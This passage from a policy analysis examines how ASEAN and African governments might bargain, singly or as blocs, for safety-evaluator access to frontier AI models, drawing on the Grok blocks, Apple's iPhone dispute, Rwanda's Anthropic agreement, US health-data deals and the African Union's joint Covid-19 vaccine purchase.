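Such a team would probably do better to specialise, as Singapore did by testing in Malay and Tamil, than to repeat AISI's work. A team in Ghana or Laos could test whether a model's safeguards hold in local languages, or whether it gives dangerous advice about local medicines. It could begin with the public product and open-weight models, and publish what it found. If the developer then fixed the faults, the team would have a record to show when it asked for more access.

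However, work of this kind rarely needs the deepest access. A developer might welcome a report on Twi or Lao but see no reason to provide a version of its model without safeguards. Specialising would persuade developers to listen and perhaps bring early access for language tests, but probably not the access needed to check what a new model could do to the national power grid. Singapore had done such work for three years and had money and well-known customers, but it still got no priority before release.

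Singapore has also sought help from another government, signing an agreement with Britain on AI safety research and testing (Thian, *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*). Other countries may soon be able to do something similar. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). This would be the cheapest route for a poor state, since Britain has already paid for the staff and the tests. But the announcement doesn't cover who would qualify, or whether developers would let AISI test an unreleased model on another government's behalf and pass on the results.

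## Southeast Asia's leverage as a group

Within one week in January 2026, three members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) blocked an American AI product, and each restored access after the product's owner made promises to it. Indonesia had put similar pressure on Apple a year earlier. Governments in the region can evidently win concessions on product safety or local manufacturing from a technology firm by closing their markets to it. None of them is known to have used the same threat to get its evaluators access to a model.

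### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside his social network X. In early January users were making sexual images of real women and children with it, often by editing ordinary photographs. X restricted image generation to paying customers, but critics thought this did too little. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, the first countries to do so, as Ng and Tarigan reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The Philippines banned it on 16 January, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

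All three governments wanted safeguards to stop Grok from producing such images. Malaysia had already demanded them by formal notice, but its regulator found that X relied mostly on users to report abuse (Koh 2026, *S'pore in talks with X*).

| Country | Blocked | Access restored | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February, on conditions | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, a procedure for incidents |
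| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Additional safety measures, which the regulator did not describe |
| Philippines | 16 January | Announced 21 January | No image manipulation and no pornographic content |

Indonesia's terms come from a letter X sent to the communications minister. The ministry called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and kept the right to block Grok again, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its block two days after officials met representatives of X. xAI told the Philippines it would modify Grok for the local market, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

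X had made its main change on 14 January, before the Philippines acted. For all users worldwide, it stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).

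These changes can't be credited to the Asian blocks alone. California announced an investigation on the same day, and Britain's media regulator, which can fine X up to 10 per cent of its qualifying global revenue, had opened one two days earlier. The letter to Jakarta and the promises to Manila are better evidence of what the blocks achieved, because those commitments came after the worldwide change and addressed each country's own demands.

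xAI probably lost little money from the blocks, because X offered Grok free of charge and access returned after 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. The company may have worried more that larger countries would also block Grok.

The three governments acted separately rather than as a bloc. Each used its own regulator and ended its block on its own date, so X could settle with them one at a time. Singapore dealt with X under its own online safety code, and Koh mentions no block there. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission opened one formal investigation for all 27 members. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced it on 26 January, after Malaysia had already restored access.

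### Indonesia's iPhone ban

In October 2024 Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met a rule requiring 40 per cent of a phone to come from local parts. Apple had previously satisfied the rule by running academies for app developers, but the government no longer accepted this. It rejected Apple's offer of $100m in November. In January 2025 it kept the ban even after Apple pledged $1bn for a factory making AirTags, which are small tracking devices (Fortune, 2025). The industry ministry objected that an AirTag is an accessory, not part of a phone. A Lowy Institute commentary defended this position and noted that Indonesia had banned Google's Pixel phones under the same rule.

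Apple and Indonesia signed an agreement on 26 February. Apple promised an accessories plant in Bandung, a $150m plant in Batam to help produce AirTags, and a semiconductor research centre, according to Fortune's *Apple tries to end Indonesia's iPhone ban with a deal* (2025). Sales were due to begin on 11 April, according to AppleInsider's *Indonesia's iPhone 16 ban will finally be lifted on April 11*. The announced plan did not include a phone factory, and Indonesia apparently accepted Apple's pledges in place of the local phone parts it had first demanded.

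Apple had a lot to lose. It shipped about 2.7 million phones to Indonesia in 2024, up from 0.3 million in 2016, which made the country its largest market in Southeast Asia (Lim, 2025, *Indonesia's 'staggering' growth puts Jakarta in a strong position*). At an assumed $700 a phone, those sales were worth about $1.9bn, although the ban covered only the newest models.

The ban harmed Indonesians much less. Apple had only 6.8 per cent of the market, so most buyers already used other brands, and people could still bring in an iPhone 16 for their own use. Indonesia acted alone and held out for about five months, which suggests that a single large member of ASEAN can make a credible threat when its citizens have good substitutes.

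### Why evaluator access is a harder concession

A developer that opens an unreleased model to evaluators gives up some control of its technology, unlike a company that changes a feature or builds a factory. xAI could adjust Grok's filters without showing anyone the underlying model, and Apple would own a useful asset for its money. In the bargaining model, the Grok blocks could succeed with little revenue at stake because the concession was so small.

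Regulators could also type requests into Grok to check whether xAI had kept its promise. An evaluator who receives an unreleased model can't easily tell whether it is the version the company uses internally, or whether the developer has turned off all the safeguards. A government threatening to block a product over access would therefore find it harder to judge when the developer had done enough.

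The Grok case also differs because the product was already on sale in the three countries and causing visible harm there, so blocking it both removed the harm and put pressure on xAI. A government that wants to test a model before release cannot block that model, so it would have to restrict the developer's existing products. Its own companies would object to losing a working tool over a dispute about testing. In Singapore, restricting Claude would also disrupt the work of the government's own engineers, who use it to write software.

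Finally, a Southeast Asian government could persuade Anthropic and still not get access to its strongest models, because the US government has already intervened to decide which foreigners may use them. The US government has little reason to object to a filter on bikini pictures or a factory for AirTags.

Apple's settlement also suggests that a developer might offer free licences or training in place of access for testing. Indonesia accepted factories for accessories in a dispute about phone parts, and a developer may expect Indonesia's neighbours to accept a similar substitute.

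### Whether ASEAN can make a joint demand

ASEAN does not appear to have publicly asked any developer for evaluator access. Its leaders had other priorities when they discussed AI at their Manila summit in November 2026. They adopted a declaration calling for affordable AI tools, cloud services and training for small firms, and encouraged members to strengthen voluntary rules, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*.

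Ministers also signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is due to enter into force 180 days later, around mid-May 2027, according to Ranosa-Joshi's *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (2026). The agreement should bring common rules on data and digital payments. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines, who chaired the summit, said ASEAN should not "just be customers to the AI revolution" and proposed that it help guide the technology, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (2026). That could include testing the technology, but he is not reported to have asked for this.

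ASEAN's closest thing to a regional evaluator is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's digital minister described it as a platform for cooperation on capacity-building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). That description includes no power to demand access to a model or take one off the market. National regulators hold the power to block products, as they showed with Grok, and ASEAN's charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus.

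ASEAN's need for consensus makes a joint threat difficult but not hopeless. On the earlier estimate, ASEAN brings Anthropic about $0.8bn a year, so a threat to cut off all of that revenue would outweigh the invented $50m cost of access if ASEAN were about 6 per cent likely to carry it out. If all eleven governments had to act and each decided independently, each would need to be about 78 per cent likely to act.

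A smaller group would need less resolve from each member. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which blocked Grok, produce about 57 per cent of ASEAN's GDP. If they threatened Anthropic without the other eight, each would need to be only about 48 per cent likely to act. The required likelihood would be higher if the revenue at stake is smaller than GDP implies, which is probably the case because Indonesia uses Claude little. But governments in the region also watch one another, and Malaysia blocked Grok within a day of Indonesia. ASEAN's charter lets some members carry out economic commitments before others if all members agree, and the three could also act outside the organisation.

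The members could also make a joint offer. Anthropic's language tests with Singapore left out Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog. A regional team could test safeguards in all of these under one contract, which would be more valuable to a developer and easier to supervise than eleven national requests. If governments also bought the AI tools for small firms jointly, they could make early access for that team a condition of the purchase. Early access seems a more realistic first request than a version of the model without safeguards.

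Staffing such a team would be difficult. A study covered in Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) found that ASEAN's members have uneven digital and institutional capacity. Laos or Timor-Leste might gain more from training than from a testing account that their staff have no time to use. The team would probably depend on Singapore for specialists, so Singapore's interests would shape what the team asked for.

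### One office for eleven countries

Singapore has more to lose from a confrontation than its neighbours. The Business Times reports that Anthropic plans to serve the region from its Singapore office and does not currently intend to open similar ones elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In October the company was advertising at least 12 jobs there, including sales posts covering all of ASEAN. It was also working to run its most advanced models on computers in Singapore.

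This arrangement weakens the other members' position. Indonesia could press Apple to build plants because Apple sells physical goods made in factories. Anthropic can sell to Jakarta over the internet from Singapore, so it would have no plant or local staff to negotiate over. Indonesia could require a local office, but it would most likely get one with a few salespeople.

On the other hand, one regional office gives ASEAN an obvious place to take a joint request, and Singapore chairs the organisation in 2027. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has called for further steps towards a single ASEAN market. Threatening to shut an AI company out of the region would fit badly with his aim of helping businesses operate across borders. Singapore could more easily use its year as chair to share what it has learned from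 working with Anthropic. During the week of the office launch, Anthropic and Singapore's AI Safety Institute trained officials and civil society groups in evaluating models, and future sessions could include evaluators from Laos or Cambodia.

Singapore already has separate agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft, and other ASEAN members look to different partners. At the Manila summit, Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to work more closely on AI rules and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Cambodia agreed in January to develop a Khmer language model with Japan. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, whose president praised his country's lead in AI at the summit. A developer can use these existing divisions by offering Singapore jobs, Malaysia data centres and the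 Philippines help with cyber defence, and each government would have reason to accept.

### Whether the region needs frontier access

Many in the region would question whether evaluator access is worth bargaining for. Chan, a political economist at Georgetown University, argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that most users there need AI that is affordable, works in their languages and stays available. Chan also warns that a public agency that builds its work around one supplier may find it too expensive to switch. On this view, governments should keep several suppliers and the practical ability to move between them.

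ASEAN governments have mostly taken the same position. When their digital ministers met Japan's in January, many stressed the importance of AI that reflects their languages and cultures and of not relying too much on foreign systems, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*. A finance minister in Manila or Phnom Penh could reasonably fund a cheap model that works in Tagalog or Khmer before paying a team to study a model the country can't buy.

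A dangerous model can harm a country that has never had access to it. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Straits Times. Banks in Bangkok run the same software as banks in New York, and someone with a comparable model could attack either. Singapore's central bank called in the heads of major banks over the risk. In May a senior minister of state told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get new models early, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

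This reply makes a stronger case for information and defensive help than for a regional evaluator. A bank needs the repaired software more than it needs the model that found the flaw, and British test results can warn Thailand about a new model's hacking skills. Foreign tests are less likely to show whether safeguards hold in Thai or how a model would affect local systems. The two views largely agree on language tests, since a model that misunderstands Khmer is less useful to a Cambodian clinic and may also be less safe.

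Chan's argument also points to demands that more members might support. A bloc could ask developers for stable prices, good performance in local languages, and notice before they withdraw a product. The same agreement could include evaluator access, which a developer might accept more readily as one clause than as a separate demand.

### Chinese models as an outside option

Southeast Asian governments can turn to Chinese open-weight models if talks with an American developer fail. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them. According to ORF Middle East, they cost about a seventh as much to use as Claude Opus 4.7, and the US government's testing centre judged them about eight months behind the American frontier. ORF considers such models already good enough for most business tasks.

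A cheap substitute makes a threat to block Claude more credible, because firms could keep working after the block. But the substitute also reduces how much revenue Anthropic would lose from a block. If a bank in Jakarta has already moved its customer service to DeepSeek, Indonesia can't threaten to take that business away from Anthropic. ASEAN would have the most leverage if its companies bought from American developers but could switch quickly. Chan's advice to keep data and software easy to move would therefore help in a negotiation as well as in an outage.

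Relying on Chinese models carries its own risks. Chan cites worries about censorship, cybersecurity and political influence on Chinese platforms. A government that runs a model on its own computers avoids sending data to China, but it still doesn't know how the company trained the model or whether it has a backdoor. Beijing could also restrict future releases. In April it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, which suggests that moving a company abroad does not put it beyond China's control.

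Washington can also discourage countries from choosing Chinese models. ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to scrutinise countries that adopt these models widely, much as they did with Huawei equipment. The pressure would be greatest on governments that want American chips for new data centres, and large open-weight models need many such chips. ASEAN has some models of its own, such as Singapore's SEA-LION and Malaysia's ILMU. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development* describes them as part of a search for alternatives to American and Chinese systems. These regional models may handle local languages well, but they are far from the frontier.

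For evaluators, Chinese models can't replace access to Claude. Chinese models lag American ones by an estimated eight months, so evaluators who tested only DeepSeek would learn about dangers after American developers had already seen them. But a joint ASEAN team could start testing Chinese models immediately, and then tell the region's hospitals and banks what it had found about systems they can afford.

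## Africa's leverage as a group

African governments have so far dealt with AI developers separately, and mostly about ordinary use. In 2026 Anthropic opened Claude to customers in the Democratic Republic of Congo and agreed to support its use in Rwanda's public services. Neither government appears to have asked for the access an evaluator needs, such as access to a model before its release or to a version without safeguards.

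### What Congo and Rwanda obtained

Until September 2026, anyone in Congo who opened Claude saw a page saying it was not available there. Some people used a VPN to hide their location and get around the block, but they risked losing their accounts. Late that month, the Ministry of Digital Economy announced that Claude and its API were officially available, following "official outreach" to Anthropic.

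Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, notes that the ministry did not say what it had asked for, what it had offered or what had changed, and that Anthropic has not explained its decision. A Congolese organisation called CENSWEB had started a public campaign for access some weeks earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether the ministry or the campaign persuaded Anthropic, or whether the company was about to open access in the country anyway.

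Congo probably didn't need much leverage, because opening a country to ordinary sales earns a developer money without giving away any control of its technology. By the GDP method used above, Congo's customers would bring Anthropic about $14m a year, though the true figure is surely lower. The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer would grant a request that has drawbacks for it.

Mbaya's main complaint is that Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries but doesn't explain why it leaves others out. A government can't offer to remove an obstacle it can't identify. Governments that want access for their evaluators face the same difficulty, and in July the European Commission made a similar complaint about how developers choose who gets their strongest cyber models. A group of states could at least ask for the criteria on behalf of all its members.

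Rwanda got more than Congo did. On 17 February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, which Anthropic describes as its first agreement with an African government to cover several sectors. Government software teams get access to Claude and the coding tool Claude Code, as well as training and free API credits. The health ministry gets help with its plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The memorandum also confirms an earlier education agreement that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers.

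Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic sets no numerical targets, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Sofi (2026) notes in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* that the agreement is also non-binding and that no outside body reviewed it. Sofi asks who could renegotiate if Anthropic raised its prices or withdrew a model that a ministry had come to depend on.

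The sharpest criticism comes from Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. He argues that Anthropic has found an easy way to get somebody else to "absorb the cost of adoption", iAfrica reports. Anthropic supplies the licences and credits, but Rwanda supplies the civil servants' time, reorganises their work around Claude and will presumably pay for Claude when the credits run out. Alayande also told Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?*, that the announcement was about adoption, which he called "market capture", rather than building local capacity. He said that training government programmers on Claude could lock Rwanda into one supplier. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that access to some of the latest models was a positive step for health and education in Africa.

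Both can be right. Rwanda's economy is worth less than $3m a year to Anthropic by the GDP method, so the country had little market leverage to lose and may have got good terms for it. But the agreement resembles the cheap separate deal in the invented example of the ten states. At the American list price of $20 a month, 2,000 Claude Pro licences cost $480,000 a year. Once ministries depend on Claude, Rwanda will find it harder to join its neighbours in threatening to restrict it.

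Neither Anthropic's account of its partnership with Rwanda nor *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities. Australia's agreement with Anthropic, signed six weeks later, provided for joint evaluations. Anthropic's announcement (2026) compared the Australian agreement to its arrangements with testing institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, which had received early access to its models. It named no African body.

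African customers can increasingly get ordinary access to frontier models without their governments' help. Cassava Technologies (2026), an Africa-focused technology group, announced in October that it had become an authorised reseller of Claude through Amazon's cloud. Ministries can now buy Claude from Cassava, but a reseller cannot offer evaluators access to unreleased models.

African governments have good reason to want more than this. Anthropic has reported misuse of Claude in Congo, the Central African Republic, Kenya, Sudan and Mali, according to PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*. The Congolese operation spread 318 articles through about 70 fake news sites. In Mali, a consultant linked to the intelligence services used Claude to design a system to monitor 25 million SIM cards without court orders. An African evaluator could check whether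 Claude's safeguards catch such requests in French, Lingala or Swahili.

However, some of this misuse served governments. Before handing over a version without safeguards, a developer would want to know who controlled the evaluator and what else they might do with the model. An evaluator that answered to several states might be easier to trust than an office inside one ministry. If so, a bloc could lower C, the cost of granting access, regardless of how much its members buy.

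### Health data as a bargaining asset

Since late 2025 the United States has offered health funding to more than 30 countries, most of them African, under agreements that also require them to share health data. Ghana and Zimbabwe refused, Zimbabwe in February. iAfrica and ICTworks both report that Nigeria and Zambia refused too, but Semafor's *Ghana ‘rejects’ US health deal over data concerns* lists Nigeria among the countries that signed. Zambia had objected to part of its agreement but not decided by May, according to Associated Press' *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* (2026).

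Ghana would have received about $109m over five years. In return, up to ten American entities could have used its health data without asking permission each time, and accessed the dashboards, reporting tools and data models behind the records. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, told the Associated Press that this amounted to "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body". Ghana's cabinet also objected to the financial commitments and to limits on the powers of its food and drugs regulator, according to Ghanamma's *US Seeks to Amend or Remove Disputed Clauses in $109m Health Deal* (2026).

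The US set a deadline of 24 April, and a source quoted in Pulse Ghana's *Ghana rejects health deal with US over concerns about sharing sensitive data* described growing pressure towards the end, but Ghana refused the health deal. In October President John Mahama said the Americans had "come again" and were willing to change or remove the clauses Ghana disliked, according to Ghanamma's *US engaging Ghana to review rejected health compact agreement* (2026). Ten days later the government was examining a revised proposal (Ghanamma, *Gov’t reviews revised US health financing proposal after initial rejection*, 2026).

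Ghana, acting alone, refused a much stronger partner and got a new offer within six months. Neither side has published the revised terms, so the outcome may still disappoint Ghana. But the refusal did bring a new offer, which a threat to Anthropic's sales in Ghana, worth perhaps $16m a year, probably would not.

A threat to withhold data is easier to believe than a threat to block Claude, because withholding data only requires a government to leave things as they are. Ghana's refusal put some money at risk, but not much. The American offer was about $22m a year, compared with $96m in American health aid in 2024.

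It is much less certain that data would be worth enough to an AI developer. The US government wanted early warning of epidemics, and it is interested in Ghana's pathogens because nobody else can report them. Anthropic might want Ghanaian health records to check how well Claude advises Ghanaian clinics, or recordings in Twi to improve how Claude handles the language. Nobody has published what such data would be worth to Anthropic, which could also buy some of it from hospitals, universities or a neighbouring country.

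Data loses its bargaining power once a government hands it over, because the developer can keep copies or a model trained on them. Storing the records in Ghana may not prevent this. *Let’s think about how we sign these agreements* (Ghanamma, 2026) reports that Ghana's digital minister, Sam George, called the data sovereignty that foreign technology firms promise African companies "a mirage" and doubted that a contract could protect data from access under foreign laws. Handing over the records also raises an ethical objection, since patients would bear the risk while the evaluator got the benefit.

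A government could avoid these problems by offering test questions instead of records. Local doctors could write medical questions in Twi or Hausa, and the evaluator would keep them. These would let a developer find faults it can't easily find itself. The evaluator could run the questions on each new version and report the errors without sharing any patient's file. In the model this raises S, the value of the evaluator's work, and the government can withdraw the service if the developer breaks the agreement.

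The health agreements also show how easily African states can be divided. Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, said he had "huge concerns" about the data terms, but more than a dozen governments still signed. Kenya signed a $1.6bn agreement in December 2025, and pressure from civil society led to an amendment under which Kenyan law prevails. A consumer group then persuaded the High Court to suspend the data-sharing parts. The Court of Appeal temporarily lifted the suspension and was due to give its final ruling on 30 October. In each country the resistance came from national institutions, and no African body negotiated for them all.

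### Proposals for joint negotiation

ICTworks argues that twenty finance ministers acting together have leverage that one alone lacks. It proposes that they set up a joint purchasing budget, agree on shared audit terms and make a credible threat to adopt Mistral or DeepSeek. It adds that a foundation could pay for an African Union purchasing office with its own engineers, lawyers and five-year budget. This would help the many ministries that have nobody who can read an AI contract closely, let alone test a model.

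*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) proposes that ministers pool their demand for cheap devices and pay for open models and African-language data. The US government can't switch off a small model that already runs on a nurse's phone. Vota's example is InkubaLM, a model with 400 million parameters that the South African company Lelapa AI trained for five African languages. Such models would give governments a better outside option for simple tasks, and the language data could also help an evaluator. But an evaluator couldn't use either to find out what Claude Mythos can do to a bank's software.

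Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council proposed four responses to the June export directive:

- **Local presence.** Governments could require developers to open regional headquarters and run their models on African computers. American export law would still bind the company, and the requirement might keep some products out.
- **Other suppliers.** Governments could buy more from China, though they would then depend on two foreign powers.
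- **African development.** States could build shared computing and research capacity, which might take five to ten years.
- **Joint negotiation.** African governments could bargain as a bloc through the African Union or a regional body.

Abdillahi considers joint negotiation the most urgent because the others take too long. She thinks the African Continental Free Trade Area, which covers most of the continent, is the most credible vehicle, but that its institutions are slow. That slowness may defeat her purpose, which is to have African governments included when Washington decides who gets access back. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and the EU, which has a permanent executive and a direct line to the White House, got no exemption in that time.

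She also draws on the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, when companies sold weaker security products abroad. In her account, those controls failed because of open-source alternatives, commercial demand and joint European pressure. African states benefited later without shaping the result. The precedent supports her warning about a two-tier market more than the case for an African bloc, because two of the three causes did not involve governments bargaining together.

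None of these proposals includes evaluator access. ICTworks comes closest with its shared audit terms, but an audit clause usually covers the service a customer has bought, not the developer's next model.

No African body appears to have publicly asked a developer for evaluator access either. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024, and more than fifty states endorsed a declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025. Sofi notes that the Union has not yet applied its strategy to commercial agreements like Rwanda's. In July 2026, Abdillahi still described a common African position on access to frontier AI as a first step to work towards. A private request is possible, but no developer or government has mentioned one.

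Among African countries, Kenya has gone furthest towards technical testing of AI models. It is the only African member of an international network of government testing bodies, and its testers took part in a 2025 exercise, led by Singapore, that examined two models in ten languages, including Swahili. Both models had downloadable weights, so the testers did not need the developers' permission. An African group requesting access to frontier models could start with this experience.

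### How large a bloc would have to be

The African Union's 55 members together bring Anthropic about $0.5bn a year, by the earlier estimate. The table shows, for three groups, how likely a cut-off would have to be to justify access that costs $50m, the same invented figure as before. The last column is for the case where every member must act and each decides independently.

| Group | Estimated annual revenue | Joint chance needed | Chance needed from each member |
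|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya | $200m | 25% | 71% |
| Twenty members of average size | $180m | 28% | 94% |
| All 55 members | $500m | 10% | 96% |

Four large economies would bring more revenue than twenty average ones and would find it far easier to act together. If the rest of the continent joined, the bloc would need a lower probability that all its members act together, but unanimity would be almost impossible. The African Union can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, which gives it a formal advantage over ASEAN. But each government would still have to enforce the block itself, and the Union cannot fine companies as the European Commission can.

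The estimate of African revenue is probably too high. If the true figure were $100m, a cut-off by all 55 members would need a 50% chance of happening for the expected loss to equal a $50m cost. The four large economies would account for only $40m of that revenue, so even a certain cut-off by those four alone would not outweigh the cost.

A promise to buy looks more realistic. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic kept about 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing. To gain $50m, it would need about $120m in additional sales. Twenty countries sharing that equally over five years would each spend $1.2m a year. Most finance ministries could find that much if they were going to buy AI tools anyway.

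Donors could help, because they already fund some of the demand. In January the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50m programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. ICTworks complains that the announcements do not explain where the programme will process patients' data, who will own any adapted models, or who will pay after the programme ends. A joint purchasing office could ask OpenAI those questions on behalf of every participating country and request testing before each new model reaches the clinics.

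The $60bn Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali, is a less promising source of leverage. Its largest hardware item is 12,000 Nvidia chips for Africa's four biggest technology economies and Morocco. That money would go to Nvidia, which cannot grant access to Anthropic's models. A month after the announcement, it was still unclear how much anyone had committed, according to ICTworks. African states also compete with one another to host AI investment, iAfrica reports, and a developer could use its choice of site to divide them, as it might with separate licences.

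### The African Union's vaccine purchase of 2021

African states have bargained as a group with foreign companies before, under more pressure than they face over AI. In November 2020 the African Union set up a task team to buy Covid-19 vaccines for its members. Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Cassava, led it. The team created the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), a single buyer that could sign contracts on behalf of governments.

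In late March 2021 AVAT ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, with an option on another 180 million, at $7.50 a dose. The firm order was worth $1.65bn. African governments would pay for their own doses, but a manufacturer might reasonably have worried that some couldn't. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) therefore guaranteed up to $2bn to suppliers. The first doses were due in the third quarter and shipped in August. AVAT expected nearly 50 million by the end of the year, and all 400 million by September 2022 if it used the option.

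Donors to COVAX, the global scheme that bought vaccines mainly for poorer countries, paid for the doses that went to 92 lower-income countries. Most African governments therefore got these doses free but had little control over when they came. The EU bought vaccines through the European Commission, which made down payments from the Union's budget, and member states paid the rest from their own budgets.

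| | AVAT | COVAX | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 220m Johnson & Johnson doses, option on 180m | AstraZeneca doses from the Serum Institute of India | 200m Johnson & Johnson doses, option on 200m |
| Ordered | March 2021 | 2020 | October 2020 |
| Price per dose | $7.50 | about $3 | $8.50, as reported |
| First deliveries | August 2021 | February 2021 | April 2021 |

The order columns show only one product per buyer, though COVAX and the EU also bought from other manufacturers. AstraZeneca's vaccine required two doses, so protecting one person cost about $6 through COVAX, compared with $7.50 through AVAT.

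The best evidence that pooling helped comes from South Africa, which also bought Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on its own. It paid $10 a dose, according to contracts the government had to release in 2023 after a campaign group sued. The bloc paid a quarter less than South Africa, its largest economy, and slightly less than the much richer EU. But Johnson & Johnson had promised not to profit from the vaccine during the emergency, so AVAT may have needed less bargaining power to get a low price than it would with an ordinary seller. AVAT also had a larger order and a bank's guarantee, which makes the effect of pooling hard to isolate.

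AVAT did much worse on timing. The EU ordered the vaccine five months earlier, before trials had shown that it worked, and got its first doses four months earlier. The EU could afford to lose its down payments if a vaccine failed. Its members had also agreed not to negotiate separately with manufacturers the Commission was dealing with, while African Union members could make their own deals. Because the vaccine was scarce, paying early mattered more than how many people the buyer represented.

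India's export restrictions then showed that a contract gives buyers little protection when the government of the country where the supplier operates blocks exports. The Serum Institute was the world's largest vaccine maker and COVAX's main early supplier. Ghana received COVAX's first shipment, 600,000 doses from the institute, on 24 February 2021. A month later, as infections rose in India, the Indian government held back exports to keep doses for its own population. COVAX warned of delays to about 90 million doses due in March and April, and the institute did not resume deliveries to it until late November. By the end of the year, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated, compared with about seven in ten people in the EU.

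The African Union had planned to buy AstraZeneca doses from the same institute but dropped the plan in April. It could turn to Johnson & Johnson because it had negotiated with more than one supplier. AVAT's contract did not depend on India, but it did not protect Africa from every diversion. Aspen, a South African company, filled and packed Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in Gqeberha, and millions of those doses went to Europe while Africans waited. South Africa had agreed in its own contract not to restrict exports. The shipments to Europe stopped that September after protests.

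The Aspen episode shows a risk in Abdillahi's first option. An African government can use a factory or data centre on its soil as leverage only if its contract allows this and no foreign authority can overrule it, as the US government could with Claude.

By 2022, donated doses were arriving in large numbers, fewer people wanted them, and Aspen received no orders for the vaccine it was licensed to sell under its own brand. An AI developer aware of this might ask an African bloc for advance payment, or a guarantee like Afreximbank's, before counting promised purchases as revenue.

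### Buying doses and asking for access

AVAT's record answers the objection that joint negotiation is too slow. The African Union went from appointing a task team to signing a contract worth more than a billion dollars in under five months. It can evidently act faster than its reputation suggests when members agree that a matter is urgent. No government has yet treated access to AI models with similar urgency.

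The comparison with vaccines fails because Johnson & Johnson meant to sell the product that AVAT wanted to buy, and the two had to settle quantity, price and dates. An evaluator asks for early use of an unreleased model or for a version without safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't sell either to the public. A larger budget doesn't reduce the risk that such a model might leak, and a payment guarantee from Afreximbank doesn't ensure that an evaluator will be discreet.

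AVAT could also choose among suppliers, because vaccines from different manufacturers served much the same purpose. When India restricted exports, African buyers could still pursue other vaccines. An evaluator who wants to know what Claude can do can ask only Anthropic for access, and would have no equivalent to turn to if an American order barred foreign testing of Claude.

Countries had a reason to join AVAT because those that stayed out didn't get its doses. With testing, a state that contributes nothing can still read the published findings, and it benefits whenever Anthropic fixes a fault. It would therefore be harder to keep a bloc of paying members together for testing than it was for vaccines.

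African states could still use AVAT's method where getting access resembles a purchase. One office could buy Claude or a competing product for several governments, with a bank guaranteeing payment, and make testing in African languages a condition of the contract. A developer already has a commercial reason to make its products work in Hausa or Amharic, and it could allow these tests without switching off any safeguards. The office could then ask to run the same tests a few weeks before each release, which would require little more from the developer. The office would have a weaker case for testing a model that its governments did not plan to buy or that the developer had decided not to sell.
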